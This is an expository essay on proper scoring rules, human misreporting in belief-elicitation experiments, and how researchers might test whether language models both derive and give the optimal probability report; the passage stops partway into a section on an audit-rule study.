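# Knowing the best report under a scoring rule and giving it: evidence from language models

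## Scoring rules, best reports and how a gap can be observed

A scoring rule is a formula that rewards or penalizes a forecaster based on the probability they reported and what then happens. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade rain forecasts, and economists use them to pay participants in experiments for saying how likely they think something is. Artificial intelligence researchers use them to train and test language models, the text-writing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nobody can observe a forecaster's belief directly, but under many scoring rules, forecasters can expect the best score on average if they report the probability they actually believe.

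Philosophers call that real probability a credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is 70% likely. Given a credence and a scoring rule, the optimal report is the one with the highest expected score, which is the average of the scores for each possible outcome, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's credence, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

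People often miss the optimal report even when money depends on it, as Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) showed for one of the most respected rules in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. Researchers usually suspect that people do not understand the rule. Language models raise another possibility, because they can often work out the optimal report when asked but may still give a different one. Studying this requires a comprehension test, which checks whether a subject can state or derive the optimal report or action, separately from whether the subject chooses it. A subject that passes this test for a rule but then gives reports or makes choices that are not optimal under it has a comprehension–behavior gap.

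### The quadratic rule

The best-known rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, penalizes the square of the error. Write r for the report and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. The loss is (r − y)². A forecaster with credence p gives probability p to the event, in which case the loss is (1 − r)², and probability 1 − p to its absence, in which case the loss is r². The expected loss is

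p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is the part of the expected penalty that comes from uncertainty about the outcome. It does not contain r, so no choice of report reduces it. The term (r − p)² is zero when r = p and positive everywhere else, so only reporting p minimizes the expected penalty, which makes the rule strictly proper.

(Some authors write scores as rewards to maximize, others as losses to minimize. Gneiting and Raftery use rewards; most of the more recent statistical literature uses losses, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Flipping the sign changes nothing of substance.)

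Suppose p = 0.7. Reporting 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Reporting 0.6 adds (0.1)², which raises the loss to 0.22, and even claiming certainty, r = 1, raises it only to 0.30. If the rule pays $10 times one minus the loss, a forecaster earns $7.90 on average by honestly reporting 0.7, $7.80 by reporting 0.6 and $7.00 by claiming certainty. The ten-cent difference between the first two gives the forecaster little reason to be exact. The added loss grows with the square of the misreport, so halving the misreport cuts the added loss to a quarter.

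Small misreports also add little expected loss under other smooth scoring rules, not just the quadratic one. For a fixed report, expected loss is a straight line in p, since p only weights the two outcomes. The expected loss of honest reporting is a curve, which is p(1 − p) for the quadratic rule. Gneiting and Raftery prove a rigorous version of a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which shows that for strictly proper rules in general, the honest-reporting curve is strictly concave and each report's line touches it only where the report equals the credence. Where the curve is smooth, the gap between line and curve grows slowly at first, so a report near the credence adds little expected loss. Under the logarithmic rule, for instance, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. At p = 0.7, the honest report has an expected loss of about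 0.611 and a report of 0.6 about 0.632, a difference of 0.02. The added loss becomes severe only far from the credence. A report of 1 has an infinite expected loss, because the event might not happen.

Under a smooth strictly proper rule, a subject that moves its reports a few points away from the best report lowers its expected score very little. A small deviation is therefore weak evidence of misunderstanding, and it is hard to detect from the subject's total score.

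### A linear score rewards exaggeration

It is easy to write down a formula that looks just as fair and rewards exaggeration. Score a report by its closeness to the truth, 1 − |r − y|. The forecaster gets r if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not, for an expected score of

pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r.

For any credence p above one half, the expected score rises steadily with r, so the best report is 1. At p = 0.7, reporting 1 has an expected score of 0.70, while reporting 0.7 has an expected score of 0.58. Below one half, the best report is 0, and at exactly one half, every report has the same expected score.

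Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives a stranger example of the same fault. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. A person with a credence of 1/3 in each color has a total absolute error of 4/3 whichever ball is drawn, made up of 2/3 for the color drawn and 1/3 for each of the others. A person with a credence of 0 in each color has a total error of 1, so their credences are always closer to the truth by absolute distance, even though they are incoherent because one of the balls must be drawn.

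Some rules fall between the linear score and the quadratic rule because they are proper but not strictly proper. One such rule gives a score of 1 if the outcome that the forecaster called more likely happens and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.7, every report above 0.5 has an expected score of 0.7, so a forecaster who reports 0.51 or 0.99 does as well as one who honestly reports 0.7.

### Paying in chances of a prize

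When a scoring rule pays in money, the best report also depends on the forecaster's attitude to risk. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 0.7 pays 0.91 of the maximum if the event happens and 0.51 if it does not. A report closer to 0.5 makes the two payments more equal, which a cautious person may want. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, point out that a risk-averse person can therefore do better with a report between 0.5 and the real probability. If a payment is worth its square root to the forecaster, a common way to model caution, the best report at p = 0.7 drops to about 0.65.

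Hossain and Okui's remedy, the binarized scoring rule, rewards the forecaster with a chance of winning a fixed prize, so that attitudes to risk should not affect the report. The experimenter computes the quadratic loss, draws a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and awards the prize if the loss is smaller than that number. A forecaster who reports probability r wins with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. Averaged over both outcomes, the chance of winning is one minus the expected quadratic loss. Since the forecaster gets either the prize or the consolation, they want only the highest chance of the prize, whatever their attitude to risk.

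The formula can be explained without algebra. *Paired-Uniform Scoring* (Wilson and Vespa, 2016) describes an equivalent game with two random draws. If the event happens, the forecaster wins when the report is above at least one of the draws; if it doesn't, the forecaster wins when the report is below at least one of them. With a report of 0.7, both draws land above the report with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the forecaster has a 0.91 chance of winning if the event happens. Both land below it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the chance is 0.51 if the event doesn't happen. When p is also 0.7, the overall chance of winning is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79.

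Here are the three rules side by side for a forecaster whose credence is 0.7:

| Report | Expected quadratic loss (lower is better) | Expected linear score (higher is better) | Chance of the prize under the binarized rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

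### Answering or abstaining

Many experiments on language models never ask for a probability under a scoring rule. They put a question, announce a penalty for a wrong answer, and allow the model to abstain. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, use the simplest version, with +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model's probability of being correct is p, answering has an expected score of

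p − (1 − p)λ,

which is above zero when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). That fraction is the break-even threshold: the probability of being correct above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. A penalty of 1 puts it at 0.5, a penalty of 3 at 0.75, a penalty of 9 at 0.9 and a penalty of 100 at about 0.99.

With p = 0.7 and a penalty of 2, answering has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so the model should answer. With a penalty of 3, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it should abstain. Answering and abstaining have equal expected scores when the penalty is 7/3.

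Wang and colleagues also calculate the points lost by a wrong choice as (1 + λ) times the distance between p and the threshold. At a penalty of 3, the loss is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, as above. At a penalty of 100, it is 29.3 points on a question where a model could have gained at most 1. A mistake in this kind of choice can therefore lose far more points than one under the quadratic rule, where the loss is never above 1.

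A theorem of the statistician Mark Schervish connects such choices to scoring rules. Levinstein explains it with the example of an umbrella. If Alice carries one, she loses 1 unit of happiness if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she goes without, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. She should therefore carry it when her credence in rain is above 2/5. Only that cutoff matters for this decision, so a credence of 0.41 serves her as well as 0.99. But Alice will face other decisions that depend on rain, with other cutoffs that she does not yet know, and an inaccurate credence will sometimes put her on the wrong side of one of them.

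Suppose the cutoff τ ranges from 0 to 1, and at each cutoff the forecaster acts as if the event will happen when the report r is at least τ. Acting when the event does not happen incurs a loss of τ, and failing to act when it does happen incurs a loss of 1 − τ. Integrating these losses over all cutoffs with equal weight and doubling the total gives the quadratic loss. If the event happens, the mistakes are at the cutoffs above r, and twice the integral of 1 − τ from r to 1 is (1 − r)². If it does not happen, the mistakes are at the cutoffs up to r, and twice the integral of τ from 0 to r is r².

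Other proper rules weight the cutoffs differently. The logarithmic rule, for example, puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. A rule is strictly proper only if every interval of cutoffs, however short, has some weight. If an interval had none, a forecaster could misreport within it without worsening their expected score.

This explains why small misreports lower the expected score so little. Someone with credence 0.7 who reports 0.6 makes the wrong choice only at cutoffs between 0.6 and 0.7. That range is narrow, and at each cutoff within it the two options are nearly equal in expected value, so choosing the wrong one loses little. Together, these losses add up to the 0.01 found earlier.

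The answer-or-abstain choice is one component of this mixture. Dividing its payoffs by 1 + λ gives the decision with cutoff τ = λ/(1 + λ), where a wrong answer loses τ and abstaining from a question the model would have got right forgoes 1 − τ. Such choices are indirect evidence of how a model would perform under a scoring rule. Each choice tests only one cutoff, and a model could make the right choice at every cutoff and still state a poor probability when asked for one.

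### Deriving an optimum, stating a credence, making a report

An experimenter can make three similar requests of a model that test different things. "The probability is 0.7; which report has the highest expected score under this rule?" tests comprehension, and anyone can check the answer. "How likely is it that your answer is correct?" is a request for the model's own probability and mentions no rule; the number the model gives is its stated confidence. "You will be scored by this rule; give your probability" is a request for the report itself. A model might do the mathematics perfectly but have no stable credence to report, or have a sensible credence but ignore the rule. A comprehension–behavior gap is a discrepancy between the derivation and the report, so bad forecasting alone does not count as one.

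In research on human subjects, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) draw a related distinction in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They separate tests of behavior inside a mechanism from tests of how participants respond to its incentives. Even in the second kind of test, though, participants respond to the incentives rather than explain which response is best and why.

The comprehension test has a weakness under proper scoring rules, because the best report is always "your true belief", and textbooks and papers repeat this constantly. A model can therefore give the right answer without having looked at the formula. Sometimes the prompt even states the answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, print the quadratic rule in their prompt and then tell the model that reporting its true subjective probability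 exactly gives the highest expected score. This is sensible if the aim is to collect honest probabilities, but it means the model doesn't have to derive the best report from the rule.

Testing whether a model can derive the best report requires a rule for which the stock advice to report one's true probability is wrong or unhelpful. The linear score works if the model has not seen it in the same textbooks as that advice, but a lopsided rule is safer. Suppose the loss for a report r is 3(1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not. If the event has probability p, the expected loss is smallest at r = 3p/(1 + 2p), which is 0.875 for p = 0.7. Reporting 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.336, compared with 0.2625 for the best report. A model that answers 0.875 has done this calculation or something equivalent, while one that recommends reporting 0.7 has repeated the stock advice.

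### Exposing a gap when the credence is hidden

Suppose two forecasters each report 0.6 under the quadratic rule, but one believes 0.6 and the other believes 0.7 and lowers the number when reporting. Both receive the same scores. If the events that a forecaster rates at 0.6 happen 70% of the time, the reports are too low, but outcomes alone don't show whether the error is in the credence or in the step from credence to report. A strictly proper rule makes honesty optimal, but whether the forecaster is optimizing is still an open question. People sometimes assume that it is when they infer that the report is the credence.

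The inference can fail even for a perfect optimizer. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, considers a forecaster with a stake in the event, such as a party loyalist forecasting an election. Under a binarized rule, the odds this forecaster reports equal the odds they believe, multiplied by the prize's value to them if the event happens and divided by its value to them if it does not. If the prize is worth twice as much to them when the event happens, a report of 0.7 (odds of 7 to 3) comes from a credence of 7/13, or about 0.54.

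Tsakas detects this by then asking the forecaster to choose between two coin tosses. The experimenter needs an action that makes the event slightly more likely, such as donating to the candidate's campaign. In the first toss, either the forecaster wins the prize and the experimenter makes the donation, or neither happens. In the second, exactly one of the two happens. A forecaster who prefers the first toss has reported too high, and one who prefers the second has reported too low. The proof assumes that the report was the best one given the stakes, so the method detects people who misreport because they gain from it. A comprehension–behavior gap is the opposite case, because the subject scores lower than it could have.

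For that case there are four approaches that do not depend on trusting the report.

An experimenter can give the subject a probability, called a supplied probability, so that the best report is known without knowing the subject's beliefs. For example, a model might be told that an urn holds seven red balls and three blue ones and asked for the probability of red. Under the quadratic rule, the best report is 0.7, and reporting 0.6 lowers the expected score by 0.01. But a model can get this right by copying the probability from the prompt. Copying fails under the linear score, where reporting 0.7 has an expected score of 0.58 and reporting 1 has an expected score of 0.70.

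Sun and colleagues make copying harder in another way. They show the model a table of past cases whose frequencies fix the probability of an event at one of 49 values from 0.02 to 0.98, and then ask for a decision under stated penalties for false alarms and misses. If the table implies 0.7 and the penalties are 6 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss, predicting the event has an expected penalty of 1.8 and predicting its absence 2.8. If the penalties are 8 and 2 instead, the expected penalties are 2.4 and 1.4, so predicting absence becomes the right decision. The drawback of a harder table is that the model may misread it, and then its credence is no longer the one the experimenter meant to supply.

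Where supplying the probability is impractical, the experimenter can pick a rule whose best report hardly depends on it. Under the linear score, a report of 0.8 is a mistake for every credence except exactly one half, so the experimenter can identify the mistake without knowing the credence. Compared with reporting 1, it lowers the expected score by 0.02 at a credence of 0.55, 0.08 at 0.7 and 0.18 at 0.95. A very high penalty for wrong answers works in a similar way. At a penalty of 100, only a credence above 0.99 justifies answering, so a model that answers a whole set of hard questions is either ignoring the penalty or almost certain of every answer. Overconfidence could therefore explain the model's answers here, but it could not explain a report of 0.8 under the linear score.

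Several decisions about the same event can together show that a subject did not always give its best report, even when no single decision shows this. Suppose a model answers a question when the break-even threshold is 0.8 (a penalty of 4) and abstains on the same question when it is 0.6 (a penalty of 1.5). Answering is the best choice only if the model's credence is at least 0.8, and abstaining only if it is at most 0.6, so no single credence justifies both choices. If each payoff is divided by 1 + λ, where λ is the penalty, the two choices together lose at least 0.2 in expected score, whatever the model's credence.

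Sun and colleagues run this check at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, where a coherent set of decisions switches at most once. With a medium amount of reasoning before each answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced coherent sets every time. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 was coherent in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on how many features the table had, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 was coherent in 71% of cases on the easiest tables and 45% on the hardest. Some of the incoherence may be noise, since a model that answers each prompt separately can form a slightly different estimate each time. Coherence also proves little, because a model that answers at every threshold passes the check, and a credence above 0.9 would justify answering every time.

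The remaining approach compares two expressions of what ought to be one credence. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.7 in one conversation and reports 0.9 for the same question under the quadratic rule in another. At least one of these numbers is not its credence. If both are scored under the quadratic rule, their combined expected loss is at least 0.02 above the minimum, and exactly 0.02 above it if the credence is 0.8. One of the two expressions can also be a choice, such as whether to answer. If a model states a confidence of 0.7 and still answers when the penalty for an error is 9, its expected score by its stated confidence is 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 points, whereas declining to answer would have scored 0.

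Such a comparison cannot show which of the two expressions is wrong. Wang and colleagues, who compare stated confidence with the decision to answer, concede that a model's underlying probability might fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does. In that case, the stated confidence is wrong and the decision may be fine.

Supplying the probability can show whether a model misapplies the decision rule or bases its decision on a different estimate from the one it reported. Sun and colleagues collected GPT-5.5's probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, then gave it back its reported probabilities, without the data, and asked for the decisions again. With medium reasoning, decisions matched the reported probabilities 98.4% of the time in separate conversations and 100% of the time when the probabilities were supplied. The model could apply the rule, and the few earlier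 mismatches probably came from using a different estimate. Without reasoning, the match rose only from 87.0% to 87.7%. This suggests the model had trouble applying the costs, although Sun and colleagues could not rule out that it never fully adopted the supplied probabilities as its own.

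## How people misreport under scoring rules

Experimenters can also give people the probability, as Danz and colleagues did in a 2022 experiment with undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a random draw picked either a red urn or a blue one, and the screen showed the chance of the red urn, which was 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8 in 10. The student then used a slider to state the probability that the draw had picked the red urn, and the binarized scoring rule turned the answer into a chance of winning $8. Danz and colleagues call any answer other than the probability on the screen a false report, whether or not the student meant to mislead anyone.

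All the students read that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. In the main treatment, the instructions also described the payment rule, the screen showed the chance of winning under each urn for every slider position, and feedback after each round gave the chance the student had earned.

With all this information, 41.5% of the reports were false, and 85% of the students gave at least one false report, according to the published paper. The abstract of the working-paper version, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), summarizes the same data as error rates above 40%. Both versions report that only 15% of participants were consistently truthful.

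Few of these errors were slips. False reports missed the probability by 17 percentage points on average. When the probability was not one half, 40.6% of reports were false even if those within 5 points of the probability count as truthful.

The errors also had a direction. When the red urn had an even chance, 24.6% of reports were false, compared with 52.8% at the other four probabilities. Of the false reports at those four, 53.7% moved toward one half and 32.6% moved toward the nearer extreme, while the rest landed on the wrong side of one half. (The difference between the first two shares falls just short of conventional statistical significance, with p = 0.058.)

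The payoffs may explain why people are tempted to report probabilities closer to 0.5. If a student knows that red has a probability of 0.8 but reports 0.7, the chance of winning falls from 96% to 91% if the urn is red and rises from 36% to 51% if it is blue. The 15-point gain is larger than the 5-point loss, but it is also less likely. Weighted by probability, the loss is 0.8 × 5 = 4 points and the gain is 0.2 × 15 = 3, so the false report lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%.

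### Less information, fewer false reports

Danz and colleagues gave other groups of about 60 students different amounts of detail about the same payments. One group got everything in the main treatment plus a calculator that took a student's true belief and gave the overall chance of winning for any report. Another group got no numbers, only the assurance that accuracy paid best. A third began the same way but was shown, after each round, the chance of winning they had earned. A fourth read a verbal description of the payment rule with no worked figures.

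| What students learned about the payments | False reports, all probabilities | False reports at 0.5 | False reports at other probabilities | Of those: toward 0.5 | Of those: toward nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Full details and calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| Feedback only, rounds 1–2 | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
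| Feedback only, rounds 9–10 | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |
| Verbal description only | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| No details | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |

(The last two columns are shares of all reports at probabilities other than 0.5.)

Students who were given no details about the incentives reported most accurately. Half of them reported the given probability in every round, compared with 15% of those given full details. Yet students with full details were more likely to say they knew how their stated belief affected their pay (83%, compared with 70% of those without details). Most of them (70%) also said they had always reported their most accurate guess, which is hard to reconcile with the 15% who reported the given probability every time.

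Danz and colleagues understate how much the feedback group's results conflict with the idea that people shift their reports toward the center. False reports became more common as these students learned what they had earned, but most of the increase came from reports that moved toward the nearer extreme.

In each round, students made two more guesses after seeing balls from the chosen urn, so they had to update the probability themselves. When the correct answer was well away from both 50% and certainty, students with full details answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, four times as often as students without details.

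### Two conditions and a direct test

Danz and colleagues use these results to argue for behavioral incentive compatibility, the requirement that people report truthfully in practice under a rule's incentives. They propose two deliberately weak conditions. First, information about the incentives should increase truthful reporting. Second, when people choose directly among the rewards the rule offers, most should choose the one that is best in theory. The binarized rule fails the first condition in the experiment above. The older quadratic rule fails it too. In an online version with 60 participants per group, payment details raised the rate of false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%.

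To test the second condition, they removed the belief question. They showed 162 students eleven pairs of lottery tickets, each with a red ticket and a blue one. The pairs offered the same chances of winning as the binarized rule gives for reports of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Students knew the probability that the red ticket would count, which was 20% in one choice and 30% in the other, and picked the pair they wanted.

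With a 20% chance of red, the best pair wins 36% of the time on red and 96% on blue, or 84% overall. But 50.6% of the students picked a pair whose two chances were closer together, and 19.8% picked one whose chances were further apart, so at most 30% picked the best pair. With a 30% chance of red, those shares were 38.3% and 18.5%, so at most 43% picked the best pair.

In their 2024 review, Danz and colleagues distinguish indirect from direct tests. Counting false reports is an indirect test, since the count can reflect confusion about the urns as well as reactions to the payments. The ticket choice is a direct test because it involves only the payments. They conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

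A student could know which pair had the highest overall chance of winning but prefer more equal chances, so the ticket choice is still not a test of comprehension.

### How well the finding holds up

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the pull toward the center, which also held in their robustness checks. Their reanalysis supports the original statistics but adds no new subjects. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered an experiment with new participants but had only 8 of the 140 hoped for.

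Earlier work had favored the binarized rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, repeated Hossain and Okui's comparison of the binarized and quadratic rules, this time with separate groups of subjects, and found that the original results held. This doesn't contradict the later evidence, because the binarized rule can do better than the quadratic rule and still produce many false reports.

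The most serious challenge comes from Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, which found very little misreporting on easy questions, with error rates far below those from Pittsburgh. Ohio State students were asked for the chance of drawing red from a jar with 12 red balls out of 20. Among students working alone, 96.6% of those given full details of the binarized rule answered 60%, compared with 92.1% of those without details. For a fair coin, fewer students answered correctly under the binarized rule with details (84.8%) than without details (93.7%).

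Healy and Kagel also had students answer in pairs and read their chats for signs of what they believed. Under the binarized rule, 8 of 61 pairs at some point reported something other than the belief they had stated in the chat. Under a price list, where subjects choose row by row between a bet on the event and a rising chance of the same prize, 3 of 61 did so. None of the 31 pairs given no payment details did. On hard questions, the chats mostly showed confusion. One pair disagreed even about the fair coin. One student said 50%, and the other said 60%, arguing that heads is always more likely. They settled on 55%.

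Healy and Kagel suspect that the two laboratories' results differ so much because of the screen design. Their students typed a number, while the Pittsburgh students clicked on a slider, saw the given probability in small print, and watched the payment figures change as they moved it. The slider alone can't explain the difference, because the Pittsburgh group without payment details used the same slider and did well. Both sets of results would fit if the payment figures distracted people from the probability. Healy and Kagel warn against saying that the original finding fails to replicate, since they changed several features at once.

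Healy and Kagel also tried a rule that rewards exaggeration, a binarized version of the linear score, without telling subjects which report was best. For the jar with a 60% chance of red, the best report is 100%, but 89.8% of the students working alone reported 60%, and only two reported 100%. They read this as an apparent aversion to lying. One student had, in their judgment, clearly worked out that 100% was optimal and then agreed to a partner's suggestion of 30%, which is hardly ever the best report under this rule. So people can report truthfully under a strictly proper rule without responding to the rule.

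### Sorting out the explanations

Confusion about the urns would affect students whether or not they saw the payment details, so Danz and colleagues use the group without details as a baseline. At probabilities other than one half, that group's rate of false reports was 20.3%, which is 38% of the rate with full details, so they attribute that share of the false reports to the task itself. The improvement with the calculator suggests that about another 25% came from failing to combine the two chances of winning into one. The remaining 37% came from something else about the incentives. These shares are rough because the calculator's effect is uncertain (p = 0.056).

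Attitudes to risk are the traditional explanation for false reports, and the binarized rule was meant to remove their effect. In line with that, students' measured risk attitudes did not predict false reporting in any treatment. But some students may have wanted to hedge in a way that the standard theory of risk leaves out. One said they were risk averse and liked that a report of 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. Another believed that keeping both chances at 75% would earn the most money. Their reports look the same, even though the first student hedged knowingly and the second was mistaken.

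The calculator can help only the second student. When students used it, their reports moved toward the center about as often as toward the nearer extreme, which suggests that faulty arithmetic caused much of the pull. It mainly helped students who scored well on a test of reflective thinking.

Laziness does not explain the false reports well. They increased over the session in the feedback group but not in the group without details, although both groups did the same work for the same time. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, a random draw decides whether the subject gets a bet on the event or a stated chance of the prize. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that revealing this mechanism's incentives also increased false reports, although subjects spent the same amount of time on the task. Sun attributes the increase to misunderstanding.

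Small losses are harder to rule out as an explanation for false reports. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers the chance of winning an $8 prize by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents on average. The loss was this small in every treatment, but only students who saw the payment figures could discover that, and some who preferred reports near the middle may then have felt free to give them. However, false reports fell when students had the calculator, which made the small loss even more obvious. Small losses also give no reason to err in one direction, so the explanation requires another motive as well.

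A general habit of answering near the middle could explain why people misreport toward the center. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found this tendency in reports about a distribution that their subjects understood, and they suggest an intrinsic bias toward the center of the scale. In Pittsburgh, though, the tendency disappeared when subjects weren't given the payment details, so a fixed habit cannot be the main cause there.

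### Do people who understand the rule follow it?

None of these experiments scored understanding separately from reporting. Economists have often inferred misunderstanding from people's choices. The classic case is Cason and Plott's *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition* (2014), which Danz and colleagues cite as a precedent. Cason and Plott gave subjects a card redeemable for $2 and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. They used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, in which a random draw sets the price and the subject sells if the draw is at least the price they named.

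The best price to name is $2, which is what the card is worth. Someone who names $3 when the draw is $2.50 keeps the card instead of selling it for 50 cents more than it is worth, and someone who names $1 when the draw is $1.50 sells it for 50 cents less. Many subjects still named other prices, often in a pattern that would make sense if sellers received their own asking price. Cason and Plott concluded that these subjects had mistaken the game for a different one, and that their prices did not reveal what the card was worth to them. *Failure of the Becker-Degroot-Marschak Mechanism in Inexperienced Subjects* (Bull, Courty and colleagues, 2019) reports new tests of this hypothesis.

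The best evidence with a separate measure of understanding comes from matching, so it bears on scoring rules only indirectly. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) studies Deferred Acceptance, a procedure that uses ranked lists to assign students to schools and doctors to hospitals. The procedure is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can get a better result by misstating their order of preference. The 542 participants each played ten rounds against three computer players, ranking four prizes whose dollar values they knew. Afterwards, they answered 18 paid questions about strategyproofness.

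Before playing, each participant got one of five descriptions. Some learned the full procedure step by step, and 76% of those who learned the traditional version could then calculate an outcome without a mistake on their first attempt. But learning the procedure barely improved their understanding of strategyproofness. On a later test of that understanding, they scored 56%, while participants who had been taught almost nothing scored 54%. Random guessing would have scored 47%.

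A much shorter description, based on *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2023), worked better. It amounts to two facts: the other players' rankings determine which prizes you can get, and you receive whichever of these you ranked highest. Your own ranking cannot change which prizes are available, so you gain nothing by misstating it. Participants given this description scored 71%, compared with 62% for those given a plain-English version of the textbook definition.

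Behavior changed less than understanding. Participants who had learned almost nothing ranked the prizes truthfully, from most to least valuable, 48% of the time, compared with 59% for those given the short description. Across all groups, though, participants who scored below 75% on the test of understanding ranked truthfully 46% of the time, and those who scored above 75% did so 83% of the time. Truthful ranking appeared to improve little until scores reached roughly 75% to 80%, and then jumped.

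Most people who passed the test also ranked truthfully. Among participants with the short description, 43% scored above 75% on the test, and 32% both did so and ranked truthfully in more than 75% of rounds. About a quarter of those who passed therefore ranked truthfully less often than that. Some of them may have understood that truthful ranking was best but not acted on it. Others may have understood this only when they reached the questions, which came after the rounds. A few may have ranked a popular prize lower to avoid the disappointment of losing it, an explanation that other researchers have proposed for such rankings.

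Gonczarowski and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, and people who concentrate might do well on both measures without one causing the other. However, the step remained when the researchers controlled for demographics, attention and cognitive scores.

Scores depended heavily on the type of question. Thirteen of the 18 questions were abstract, such as whether a different ranking could have won a particular prize, and five were practical, asking how to earn the most money. With the short description, participants averaged 81% on the abstract questions but only 46% on the practical ones, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Among those who had learned the traditional procedure, more than half got every practical question wrong, which suggests they firmly believed the opposite of the truth. The practical questions also predicted behavior better, and they are closest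 to a comprehension test in the sense used here because they ask which action is best.

Whether people can calculate a procedure's outcome is a poor guide to whether they know what to do, which may help explain why earlier studies disagree. Gonczarowski and colleagues describe an experiment by Guillen and Hing in which quiz performance did not correlate with truthful ranking, and one by Bó and Hakimov in which it did. Both experiments used a single quiz question on how the procedure works.

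### From a misreport to a credence

When subjects misunderstand a rule, economists usually blame the measurement and draw no conclusion about whether the subjects have beliefs. An experiment by Danz and colleagues, in which nobody told the students the probability, is a good example. They repeated a well-known study of gender and competition, in which students add up numbers and later estimate their chances of ranking first in a group of four. When students weren't given the payment details, men put their chances 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. When students were given the details, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

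The students learned the payment details after they had done their sums, and a formula for awarding a $4 prize is no evidence about who added fastest. The details therefore probably changed what the students reported, not how confident they were. A researcher who took the second set of reports at face value would wrongly conclude that men and women were equally confident.

Similarly, a student who reports 0.5 when the screen says 0.8 may have understood the 0.8 and misjudged the payments, so the false report is weak evidence that the student lacks a credence. It is also no evidence that the student has one, because someone with a precise credence and someone with only a vague hunch could misread the same payment table and give the same wrong number. Danz and colleagues question whether it is reasonable to assume that participants hold exact probabilistic beliefs, and suggest asking coarser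 questions, such as whether an event is more than 30% likely. The economist Alvin Roth similarly says in *Eliciting beliefs is a difficult task* (2022) that people can act as if they had coherent beliefs even though nothing in their heads closely matches the Bayesian picture.

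## Whether models can work out the best report

The students in the urn experiments did not have to write down which report was best before making their own, so researchers could only guess how many of them knew. With a language model, an experimenter could easily ask for the best report under a quadratic, logarithmic or binarized rule in one conversation and collect the model's own reports under the same rule in others. No published study appears to have done this, so the evidence that models can derive the best report is indirect. It comes mostly from choices between gambles and decisions about whether to answer a question.

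Researchers use scoring rules with language models but rarely test whether the models understand them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) includes a prompt that names squared error as the scoring rule and then requests the model's best estimate. Sun and colleagues even tell the model in their prompt that honest reporting is optimal. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) applies the rule only after the model has answered, to grade the probability it attached to its answer. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes models trained with several proper rules as the reward. Such training can improve a model's reports even if the model could not explain why they are better.

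### When a proper score stops rewarding truth

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models can work out the best report, although the reports it studies are about influence rather than probability. A model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question influenced its answer. To check a rating, a verifier changes that part of the question a few times and records how often the answer changes. The score is the quadratic loss between the rating and that frequency.

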